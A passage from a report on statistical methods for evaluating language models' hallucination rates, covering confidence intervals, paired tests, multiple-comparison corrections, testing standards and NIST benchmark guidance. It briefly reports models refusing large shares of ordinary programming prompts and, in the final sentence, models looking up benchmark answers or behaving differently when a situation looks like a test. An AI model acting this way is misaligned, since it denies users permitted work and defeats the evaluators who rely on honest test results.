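The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, and the interval may be too narrow if the difficulties don't follow the assumed curve. This is a concern for factuality benchmarks that keep only the questions models got wrong, because that filter can cut off one side of the curve. Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models only when they fit the data well, and note that the method offers ways to check the fit. The difficulty estimates can also expose faulty questions. In GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related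 to the question writers' difficulty labels.

Mixed models also show where more runs would help. The language models scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables and one about whether an argument is valid. On the table questions, they were more consistent from run to run but differed more between questions. Repeated runs would therefore help more on the argument task, and new questions would help more on the table task. For a single hallucination rate from thousands of questions, the simple average is good enough. A mixed model is more useful for a small, expensive benchmark on which many language models have been tested.

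### What an error bar shows

Even correctly calculated error bars can mislead if the chart doesn't say what they represent. Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that most AI developers who draw error bars make them one standard error long in each direction. Epoch AI, for instance, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and plots one standard error either side of the average. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, and must be roughly doubled in length to give a 95% interval. For 40 errors in 1,000 answers, it would run from 3.4% to 4.6%, while the 95% interval would run from 2.8% to 5.2%.

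Some labels also leave the source of the variation unclear. Arawjo quotes one from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and notes that it omits the type of interval and the confidence level. Read literally, the label describes bars that cover only the variation between runs, so they would apply to the fixed test and be too short for new questions. A complete label for the example in this section's first table might read "95% Wilson interval, 1,000 independent questions, one run each, for new questions of the same kind".

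## When is a difference between two models real?

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses two methods to decide whether a new model differs from older ones. For disallowed content, such as hate speech, OpenAI compares the models prompt by prompt with a paired test. For gender bias, where the models scored 0.0093, 0.0072 and 0.0101, OpenAI concludes from their overlapping confidence intervals that they don't differ meaningfully. Only the paired test is reliable, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

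### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A gets 55 wrong and B gets 40 wrong. The Wilson interval runs from 4.2% to 7.1% for A and from 3.0% to 5.4% for B, so the intervals overlap.

Two intervals separate only when the difference is larger than both margins added together. That standard is too strict, because chance rarely pushes one rate up by its full margin and the other down by its full margin in the same test. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be:

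SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

When two models' scores have the same standard error, a difference of more than 2.8 times that error is statistically significant, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The models' separate 95% intervals overlap until the difference reaches 3.9 times the standard error, so overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant.

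For A and B, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.72² + 0.62²) = 0.95 points. The difference of 1.5 points has an interval from −0.4 to 3.4, which includes zero. But this calculation doesn't account for both models answering the same questions.

### Comparing the models question by question

Both models got 30 of the questions wrong, so 25 questions defeated only A and 10 defeated only B. Score each question 1 if only A got it wrong, −1 if only B did, and 0 if the models did equally well. The average score is (25 − 10)/1,000, or 1.5 points, the same difference as before. With b and c as the two counts, its standard error is:

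SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n = √(35 − 0.225) / 1,000 = 0.59 points

The 95% interval is now 0.3 to 2.7 points, which excludes zero. It is narrower because an unusually hard set of questions raises both models' error rates, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that increase. If each model answered a separate set, the tester would need about 2,600 questions per model for the same precision. Miller recommends reporting paired differences whenever possible, because they add precision without requiring more questions.

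Claims in long responses can't be paired like this, because two models rarely make the same claims. The tester can instead pair the responses by prompt and use a bootstrap. Each round resamples whole prompts, keeps both models' responses to each one, and recalculates the difference between the two claim-level rates. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% confidence interval. The same method works for AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, whose denominator depends on the model.

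All of this requires results for every item. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) publishes them for all 19 models, so anyone can compare any two. Where only totals are public, one model's own standard error can stand in for the paired standard error of the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are about equal on many benchmarks. For A and B, that would give 0.72 points instead of 0.59. Wang's data come from tests with right or wrong answers, such as programming and mathematics, and the analysis doesn't account for clustering, so the rule is only a rough guide for hallucination rates.

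### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the questions that exactly one model got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of those 35 errors would be equally likely to come from A or B, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10, in either direction, would be 1.7%. This is the p-value, and by convention a p-value below 5% counts as significant.

An approximate version of the test counts the difference as significant if (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) is above 3.84. Here it is 14²/35 = 5.6. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, uses the exact version when b + c is below 25 and the approximation otherwise. It also reports an interval for the difference.

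The outcome depends heavily on how many errors the models share. In every row of this table, A gets 55 of 1,000 questions wrong and B gets 40 wrong:

| Both wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 0 | 0.7 to 2.3 points | below 0.001 |
| 30 | 25 | 10 | 0.3 to 2.7 points | 0.02 |
| 10 | 45 | 30 | −0.2 to 3.2 points | 0.11 |
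| 2 | 53 | 38 | −0.4 to 3.4 points | 0.14 |

Each model's error bar would look the same in all four cases, so a chart with one error bar per model can't always show whether two models really differ. A paired test can't always show this either, because it doesn't correct for a grader that was stricter with one model or a web search tool that only one model had.

### How small a difference can a test detect?

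The power of a test is the chance that it finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Testers usually aim for 80%, which requires this many questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference on a single question. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 2%, using a separate sample of questions for each model. Then V is 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.058, and the tester needs 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.02², or about 1,140 questions per model.

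With shared questions, V is the share of questions that only one model gets wrong, minus δ². The number then depends on how many of the better model's errors the other model also makes:

| Share of the better model's errors that the other also makes | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| No more than by chance | 1,140 |
| Half | 780 |
| Three quarters | 580 |
| All | 385 |

A tester can estimate the overlap from a small pilot or from older models' results.

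The formula can also be solved for the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For A and B, that is 1.7 points with pairing and 2.7 without. Even if the true difference is exactly the observed 1.5 points, it would be significant in only about 72% of repeats with 1,000 new questions, so a failed replication would be weak evidence against the original result.

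A result that is not significant doesn't mean that two models are equal. OpenAI calls GPT-5.5 Instant "comparable" to its predecessor in every category of disallowed content where the change was not significant. In one of them, hate, the share of acceptable responses fell from 90.4% to 82.7%. The smaller fall for sexual content, from 85.7% to 80.6%, was significant. The hate test may have had fewer prompts, or the models may have disagreed on more of them. Either way, the decline could still be real. To claim that two models are equally good, a tester should decide how large a difference would matter and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

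Repeated runs help more with a comparison than with a single model's rate. Pairing removes much of the variation between questions but leaves the random variation in each model's answers, which Wang found was usually the larger part of what remains. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, a difference typically has to reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. Pairing with enough runs to average out the randomness lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

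### Ten comparisons between five models

If two models are equally good, a test with a 5% threshold finds a significant difference about one time in 20. A leaderboard of 20 models has 190 pairs, so the test would find a significant difference in nine or ten of them on average, even if all the models were equally good.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, corrects for this in a study of invented software packages. Programs often rely on other people's packages, and a model may recommend one that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register that name and publish malware under it. Churilov gave five models the same 39,969 programming prompts and checked the recommended names against the live package registries.

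Five models make ten pairs, and Churilov used Holm's method to keep the chance of even one false alarm among them below 5%. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by 10, the next by 9, and so on. It stops at the first result above 0.05, and that pair and all later ones count as not significant. For false names as a share of all package mentions, the seventh p-value, which compares Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, is about 0.003. Multiplying it by 4 gives 0.012, which is still significant. The eighth is about 0.20, which becomes 0.61, so the method stops there.

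The corrected tests also give a range of ranks for each model. Its best possible rank is one more than the number of models that did significantly better, and its worst leaves below it only the models that did significantly worse. The ranks here follow from Churilov's results, with 1 for the lowest rate:

| | Refused | False names, of all package mentions | Rank | Responses with a false name | Rank |
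|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63% | 1 | 2.34% | 1–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2 | 2.75% | 3–4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3–5 | 3.39% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80% | 3–5 | 2.66% | 3–4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.02% | 3–5 | 2.15% | 1–2 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per response, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. A refusal contains no package names, so it lowers only the response-level rate. Among the prompts each model answered, GPT-5.4-mini's rate is 3.1%, higher than Haiku's 2.4% and DeepSeek's 2.7%. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because the prompts GPT-5.4-mini refused may have been harder or easier than the rest. Churilov publishes the refusals and both rates with Wilson intervals, so readers can see why the order changes.

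The tests are unpaired even though the models shared the same prompts, which makes them less sensitive at the response level. They also treat package mentions as independent, although the same false names recur. Haiku's 1,098 false mentions contain only 605 different names. If that clustering raised the variance by more than about 40%, Haiku's per-mention lead over Sonnet would no longer be significant. The response-level test has only one result per prompt and also favours Haiku, so the lead is probably real.

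Churilov also reports a null result well. A list of invented names had become public by accident, so Churilov tested whether attackers or others were more likely to register those names than similar unpublished ones. In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished names. The interval for the difference runs from −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points, and Churilov adds that the test could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%.

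With many more comparisons, Holm's method can miss a lot of real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. With that correction, *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) still found significant differences between most pairs of models, but not between those with nearly equal scores.

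Models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard often have nearly equal scores. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined 394 adjacent pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that only three differences were statistically significant, even on an uncorrected test. For most of these models, a range such as "3rd to 9th" would be more accurate than a single rank.

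### The best of several runs

Holm's method can correct only for comparisons the tester reports. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could test several variants of a model privately on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and publish only the best. In its simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

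The same selection makes a hallucination rate look too low. If k variants are equally good, the lowest measured rate is on average:

true rate − E × SE × √(1 − ρ)

E is 0.56 for two variants, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for 20. The correlation ρ measures how closely the variants' results move together. Suppose five variants all have a true hallucination rate of 4% and the tester gives each 1,000 questions. The lowest measured rate will be about 3.3% if the variants get separate questions and their results are uncorrelated, or about 3.6% if they share questions and the correlation is 0.75. An outsider usually knows neither the number of variants nor their correlation, so there is no standard correction to apply.

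Choosing the best setting has a similar effect. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate in a results table with the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". If the note applies to that rate, the 4.2% is the best result from several reasoning settings, and users of the other settings should expect a higher rate. As with prompt tuning, a developer can avoid this bias by testing the chosen variant or setting on a separate set of questions and reporting that result. The developer can also publish every run so that readers can take the average.

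### A preregistered study of confident errors

Testers can also try several analyses and report the most favourable. To prevent this, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues registered their hypotheses, scoring rules and analysis plan before scoring any responses for *Wrong with Confidence* (2026). They gave five models 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with the main subject removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

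The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they answered, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions. These two rates cover different sets of questions, so Sadi and colleagues also looked at the 469 cases in which a model answered both forms. The model was right only on the complete question in 97 of them, and only on the incomplete one in 20. The error rate in these cases was therefore 16.4 points higher on the incomplete questions, with a p-value far below 0.001 by McNemar's test.

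McNemar's test treats the 469 cases as independent, although up to five of them come from the same question. Sadi and colleagues therefore also used a mixed model that allows for differences between questions and between language models. It gave an odds ratio of 4.12, so removing the subject multiplied the odds of an error on a given question by about four. The odds ratio calculated from the overall error rates is only 1.69.

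The two ratios differ because the questions varied widely in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 2.8 on the log-odds scale. If a medium question has a 50% chance of an error, multiplying the odds by 4.12 raises that chance to 80%. The same multiplication raises the chance from 6% to 20% on a question one standard deviation easier, and from 94% to 99% on a question one standard deviation harder. Many questions were already very easy or very hard, and their chances of an error rise by fewer percentage points, so the overall error rate rises much less than the rate on a medium question. The overall rate rose by about a third, so neither ratio means that the models made four times as many errors.

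One registered prediction was that the models would do at least 15 points worse on incomplete specialist questions than on complete general ones. The difference was 38.2 points, with an interval of 23.3 to 52.2. Sadi and colleagues calculated this interval by resampling whole questions with all their answers. Treating every answer as independent would have made it about half as wide. The lower limit is still well above the predicted 15 points, but the difference combines the effect of a missing subject with that of a harder field.

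Sadi and colleagues also list nine departures from the study's plan. The largest came after they noticed that both raters had counted many requests for clarification as errors. They relabelled 247 replies as abstentions and published the original labels. The raters had agreed closely (kappa 0.853), so neither the agreement figure nor a significance test would have revealed the problem.

### Significant, important and "52.5% fewer"

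With enough questions, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. A split of 25 to 10 has the same p-value whether it comes from 1,000 questions or 100,000, but the difference is 1.5 percentage points in the smaller test and only 0.015 in the larger. Haiku's significant advantage over Sonnet in Churilov's study was one false package name in about 220 mentions, and a programmer would have to check the names from either model. Sadi and colleagues registered a minimum difference in advance, which separates the question of whether a difference exists from whether it matters.

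Developers often publish only a relative reduction. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), reports "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, without giving the two rates. That could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5%, which would remove about one false claim per ten claims, or from 0.2% to 0.095%, which would remove about one per thousand. The phrase could even describe a model that makes the same share of errors in shorter answers.

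The precision of the figure is also unknown. If the old model made 40 false claims and the new one made 19, out of the same number of independent claims, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from 18% to 72%. With 4,000 and 1,900 false claims, it would run from 50% to 55%. For models A and B, the fall from 5.5% to 4.0% is a relative reduction of 27%, with an interval from 7% to 43%.

Relative reductions are especially unstable when the rates are low. The current table lists a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the revisions that Forlini reported, these figures were briefly 2% and 9.4%. The absolute reduction hardly changed, from 7.4 points then to 8.0 now, but the relative reduction fell from 79% to 66%.

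The wording of a comparison can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for errors, GPT-5.5's claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's. Taken literally, this means at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since a 23% increase on anything higher would exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead have meant 23% fewer false claims. The share of responses with an error fell by only 3%, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

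## What do established testing standards require of a report?

Exam boards and psychologists had to report scores, and differences between scores, long before AI developers did. Their main rulebook is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The three bodies have published it together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*.

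The 2014 edition is the latest. In June 2024, the three bodies announced a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). In 2026, AERA and NCME were still asking their members for comments on the proposed changes. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that many people in the field want the new edition to cover AI and automation. The current edition concerns tests of people and doesn't bind AI developers, but most of its rules make sense for a hallucination rate.

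### What the Standards ask for

The first requirement is validity, the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. The *Standards* reject the phrase "the validity of the test" because a test has no validity of its own. For example, the 40% hallucination rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-5 on SimpleQA is good evidence about how often the model gets obscure facts wrong without web access, but it is no evidence that 40% of ChatGPT's everyday answers are false. If readers are likely to draw an unsupported conclusion, Standard 1.3 asks the developer to warn them. Such a warning might have prevented The Decoder's misreading of the SimpleQA scores in 2024.

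A test can miss part of what it is meant to measure, or measure something else as well. A benchmark of short questions leaves out long answers, which matters if the tester wants to know about factuality in general. Epoch AI's SimpleQA Verified scores reflected models' willingness to guess as well as their knowledge, until Epoch AI told the models to guess.

Several other standards translate easily:

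| Standard | What a report should give | For a hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | How the tester chose expert judges, whether they worked independently, and how well they agreed | Who labelled the calibration sample, and their agreement before any discussion |
| 1.10 | The test conditions, and how they differ from normal use | Instructions, tools and reasoning effort |
| 1.11 | How the tester chose the content, and why | Where the questions came from, including any filter for difficulty |
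| 2.3 | The precision of every score that readers will interpret | A margin for each subject, not just for the total |
| 2.4 | The standard error of a difference, if the report emphasises the difference | A margin for "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" |
| 2.7 | The consistency of the scorers and, separately, of the test taker | Grader agreement on the same answers, and variation when the model answers again |
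| 2.19 | How the tester calculated each reliability figure, and from which test takers | The models, dates and number of runs behind the figure |

Some reports in earlier sections would not meet these standards. Jackson and colleagues did not give the agreement figure that Standard 1.9 requires for AA-Omniscience's first grader, and OpenAI gave no standard error for its 52.5%.

Under Standard 2.19 of the *Standards*, it is unacceptable to write only that a test's reliability is 0.90. A better report would say that 0.90 is the correlation between two forms of the test given on successive days, and that the data came from 400 tenth-grade students at five suburban schools in New York State.

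Meeting every standard would be expensive for a small benchmark, but the amount of evidence needed can depend on the stakes. The *Standards* allow lower precision when a decision is easy to reverse or other information will confirm it. A programmer who can easily switch models needs less evidence than a hospital about to sign a five-year contract.

### Secret questions and a public manual

A tester can publish its methods without publishing the questions. College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps the questions secret before an exam, but its *SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2017) covers the test's specifications, how questions are developed, how test forms are put together, security, scoring and reliability. It also includes nine pages on how College Board makes scores from different forms comparable, and an analysis of how well the scores predict first-year university grades. College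 Board published another manual for the digital SAT in 2024.

Reports on single exams also include the results. The *SAT Suite of Assessments Administration Report* for Connecticut covers 37,688 students who took one of five forms of the exam in spring 2019. It gives the reliability and standard error of measurement for each form with at least 100 test takers. The two largest forms had 17,296 and 18,612 test takers, and one had only four, which was too few to analyze.

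The OECD documents the grading of PISA, its international survey of what 15-year-olds can do, in a similar way. About a third of the questions in mathematics, reading and science are open-ended, so people have to grade the answers. The OECD evaluated and reported how consistent this grading was in 2022. Independent contractors also visited an average of 15 schools per country to check that staff followed the procedures.

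Outsiders can't use a manual to check a particular question, and they still have to trust the organisation that wrote the manual. Automated grading makes checking harder. The publisher's description of the *Standards for educational and psychological testing* mentions a tension between proprietary algorithms, such as those that score essays, and users' need to evaluate them. Even so, an outsider can learn from these documents how the questions relate to the subject, how consistent the scoring was and how precise the scores are.

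### Reliability and the standard error of measurement

In everyday language, a reliable model is one that is usually right. In testing, reliability describes the scores, and means how consistent they would be if the tester repeated the test with other questions, graders or occasions. Classical test theory, the oldest approach, splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

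The true score is the average over an unlimited number of repetitions of the test, so it includes any bias that is the same every time. A wrong answer key, for instance, lowers validity but not reliability. The strict grader that turned a 4% hallucination rate into 8.8% could therefore produce very reliable scores.

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up, and reliability is the true scores' share of the total:

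reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose students' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and a reliability of 0.91. The standard error of measurement is 100 × √(1 − 0.91) = 30 points, so a student's score has a 95% margin of error of about 59 points either way.

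Nobody can observe true scores, so testers estimate reliability from correlations. They can give the same people two forms of a test, repeat one form later, or split one test into halves. For a benchmark, a tester could correlate the models' hallucination rates on the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full-length test is about 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.80 gives 0.89. But if the data come from one run and one grader, this figure leaves out the variation between runs and between graders. Under Standard 2.6, testers should therefore not treat different kinds of reliability coefficient as interchangeable.

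Reliability also depends on how much the test takers differ. Suppose a benchmark measures every model's hallucination rate with a standard error of 1 point. If the observed rates in a mixed group of models have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 1 − 1²/15², or 0.996. If the standard deviation among only the leading models is 1.25 points, the reliability for that group is 1 − 1²/1.25², or 0.36. The benchmark therefore ranks the leading models badly, even though it ranks the mixed group almost perfectly with the same standard error.

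Raising the coefficient from 0.36 to 0.90 would take 16 times as many questions of the same kind, according to the formula that corrects the split halves. A developer could also raise it without adding questions, by including some weak models from 2023. The *Standards* describe this problem for tests that span several school grades, where a single coefficient for all the pupils gives a "spuriously inflated" impression. The standard error of measurement depends much less on who takes the test, so it is the better figure to publish for a benchmark.

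The standard error also changes with the score. With 1,000 independent questions, it is 0.6 percentage points for a hallucination rate of 4% and 1.6 points for a rate of 50%. If a user will accept or reject a model based on a cutoff rate, precision near that cutoff matters most, and the report should give the standard error there (Standard 2.14).

Under Standard 2.16, a report should estimate how often a test taker would be classified the same way twice. Suppose a customer accepts only models with a measured hallucination rate below 5% on 1,000 questions. Two tests with different questions would lead to the same decision about 90% of the time for a model with a true rate of 4%, but only a little over half the time for a model with a true rate of 4.8%.

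### More questions or more graders?

Classical test theory has a single error term. Generalizability theory splits the error by source, which lets the tester work out what would reduce it most. Suppose two graders judge three models' answers to the same questions and find these hallucination rates:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| Model B | 8% | 12% | 10% |
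| Model C | 9% | 15% | 12% |
| Average | 8% | 12% | 10% |

Grader 2's rates are four points higher on average. If that gap were the same for every model, model A would have rates of 6% and 10%, and model C would have 10% and 14%. The actual rates for A and C differ from these by one point each. These differences are the interaction between models and graders, and they would include the effect of a grader's preference for its own model family.

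To estimate the interaction's variance, the tester sums the squared differences and divides by (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 2, which gives 4/2 = 2. The models' averages of 8, 10 and 12 have a variance of 4. Each average combines two graders, so the interaction accounts for 2/2 = 1 of that, which leaves 3 for differences between the models. The graders' averages have a variance of 8, and subtracting 2/3 for the interaction leaves 7.3 for differences in strictness.

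Two graders and three models are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, and the table can't show how much the questions matter. A larger study would keep each grader's verdict on each answer, scored as 100 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The same method then splits the variance into seven parts. Suppose the results are:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 | Some models hallucinate more than others |
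| Items | 250 | Some questions are harder for every model |
| Graders | 4 | Some graders are stricter overall |
| Models × items | 400 | Different models fail on different questions |
| Models × graders | 1 | Graders are stricter with some models |
| Items × graders | 36 | Graders are stricter on some questions |
| All three together | 200 | Everything else, including chance |

The variance for models is what the test is trying to measure. The rest is error, but how much of it matters depends on the purpose. A question that is hard for every model, or a grader that is equally strict with all of them, doesn't affect the ranking. It does affect each model's hallucination rate. With I items and G graders, the two error variances are:

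error in comparing models = 400/I + 1/G + 200/(I × G)

error in the rate itself = error in comparing models + 250/I + 4/G + 36/(I × G)

The square roots are standard errors, in percentage points:

| Items | Graders | Comparing models | The rate itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

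A tester with 100 questions gains more from adding another 100 than from adding a second grader, but with 1,000 questions the second grader helps more, especially for the rate itself. Even with unlimited questions, a single grader would leave a standard error of √(1 + 4) = 2.2 points. A tester can run a small study like this to decide how to spend the remaining budget.

The calculation treats the graders as a random sample of all the graders that the tester would accept, so a mistake they all share doesn't appear as variance. Variation between runs is counted in the models × items figure rather than separately, because each model answers each question only once.

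### Linking an old version to a new one

Generalizability theory treats questions as interchangeable draws from a large pool. Item response theory instead estimates how hard each question is. In a common version, the chance that a test taker answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong from weak test takers. If a is 1, a test taker whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit below has a 27% chance. The simple mixed model described earlier is the special case in which a is 1 for every question. Keller and colleagues used a fuller form of that model.

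Under this formula, easy questions add little precision to the ability estimate for a strong model. A question's information, meaning its contribution to that precision, is a² × P × (1 − P), and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. If a is 1, the standard error is 0.20 for a hundred questions that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and 0.71 for a hundred that it has a 98% chance of answering correctly.

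Item response theory can put test takers on the same scale even if they answered different questions. Exam boards need this because they use new questions for each exam, and one version, or form, may be harder than another. Adjusting scores for such differences is called equating. Kolen (2025), in *Linking and Equating I CTT Methods*, explains that equating is useful when people take different forms but have to meet the same standard. If exam boards reported only raw scores, people who got the easier form would have an advantage.

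One way to equate two forms is to include some of the same questions in both. NCME's *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) lists this among the standard designs, under the name "nonequivalent groups with anchor test". It would work for a benchmark too. Suppose an older model took only the old version and a newer model took only the new one:

| | Old version | Questions in both versions | New version |
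|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70% correct | 60% correct | not tested |
| Newer model | not tested | 75% correct | 72% correct |

The newer model's real improvement on the new version is about 16 points, although the headline scores of 70% and 72% differ by only 2. On the shared questions, the older model's odds of a correct answer were 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the newer model's were 75 to 25, or 3, which is twice as high. The newer model's odds on the new version were 72 to 28, or 2.57, so the older model's would be about half that, 1.29, which is an accuracy of 56%. The new version is therefore much harder than the old one. This shortcut assumes that the questions within each version are about equally hard. A full analysis would estimate each question's difficulty.

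The OECD links PISA surveys this way, combining new questions in each survey with "trend items" from earlier ones. It had published some of the 2018 reading questions, so for 2022 it had to rebuild groups of questions from the remaining pool. OECD's *Scaling PISA data* (2023) notes that this was done "in a way that minimized the changes".

Artificial Analysis could try the same with AA-Omniscience, using the questions it kept unchanged in version 1.1. That version also changed the grader, so Artificial Analysis would have to grade the old and new answers with the same one. The kept questions are also not a representative sample of the original ones, because Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy.

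The method fails if the newer model has seen the shared questions in training. These are the questions it is most likely to have seen, because they are older than the rest. Suppose it learned some of the answers and would otherwise have got only 68% of the shared questions right. With that score, the older model's estimated accuracy on the new version would be 65% instead of 56%, and the real improvement would be 7 or 8 points instead of 16.

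Models often allow a simpler design, also on NCME's list, in which one group takes both tests. People get tired and remember questions, but a tester can give both versions to any model its developer still offers. If the older model in the example is still available, the tester can measure its accuracy on the new version directly.

### How well do these methods transfer to AI?

Human tests have far more test takers than language model benchmarks have models. If half of the 17,296 students who took one SAT form in Connecticut answered a question correctly, the estimate of its difficulty would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If half of the 36 models in AA-Omniscience's first results did, the standard error would be 8.3 points. The 36 models would also fall short of the Connecticut report's minimum of 100 test takers for analysing a form.

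Models are also more closely related to each other than students are, because they share training data and many are versions of the same model. If the 36 models came in families of six and their results on a question had a correlation of 0.3 within each family, they would be as informative as about 14 independent models, and the standard error would rise to about 13 points. Estimates of a single question's difficulty would then be nearly useless. A link between two versions of a test is less affected by this correlation, because it averages over hundreds of questions.

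It's also unclear what population the models on a leaderboard represent. A sample of students represents other students, including next year's, but a leaderboard includes only the models that developers released and someone chose to test. Different questions may be hard for next year's models, so a difficulty estimate from 2025 may not hold for a model from late 2026.

Students, like models, may have seen a question before the test, and exam boards worry about unequal preparation. *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"* (National Academy of Education, 2020) lists differences in students' opportunity to learn the material and in their familiarity with the question formats among the threats to comparable scores. Few students could memorise thousands of leaked answers, but a model can learn them from its training data.

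A high reliability coefficient does not rule out that a model has memorised some of the test's answers. Suppose a model hallucinates on 10% of unfamiliar questions but has memorised the answers to 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. Its measured rate will be about 8% in every run and in both halves of the test. Only new questions would reveal the 10% rate.

Repeated testing is easier with models than with people. The *Standards* point out that testers usually can't repeat a test often enough to estimate the standard error for each person, so they calculate an average over many people instead. A tester can ask a model the same questions a hundred times in separate conversations, and the earlier answers won't affect the later ones. The tester can therefore measure the variation between runs for each model, without assuming that it is the same for all of them.

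### What the guidance for AI asks for

In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices for people who run automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period ended on 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the draft in the guide it published in July.

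The reporting practices in the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 resemble those in the testing standards. The draft distinguishes random variation in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of test items, and suggests publishing results for each item along with the totals. It also treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice and asks evaluators to qualify their claims. These details come from *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which Princeton University researchers support the draft but ask for more attention to reliability.

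The Princeton researchers use "reliability" to describe the AI system, not its score. A system that always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks has the same average accuracy as one that has a 70% chance of solving each task. But a user can learn to avoid the 30 tasks the first system fails, while the second may fail on any task. Averaging over many runs gives a precise score but hides this difference. The researchers therefore want evaluators to run each task several times and publish how much its results vary.

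They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. They call the findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks. Their study concerns agents, which carry out tasks, but the argument also applies to factual questions. A newsroom can check a model's answers more carefully on subjects where it is known to be weak, but not if the errors appear in different subjects each day.

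They also found that faulty answer keys distort some measures more than they distort accuracy. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly all the systems appeared better at predicting their own failures. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key marks its answer wrong.

The international network's guide is for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. It recommends that they define what they want to measure before they start, check that the benchmark measures it, and use power analysis to choose the number of questions. It also recommends recording the model version, settings and code, and reading some of the transcripts. The guide warns that models may look up benchmark answers online or behave differently when the situation looks like a test.

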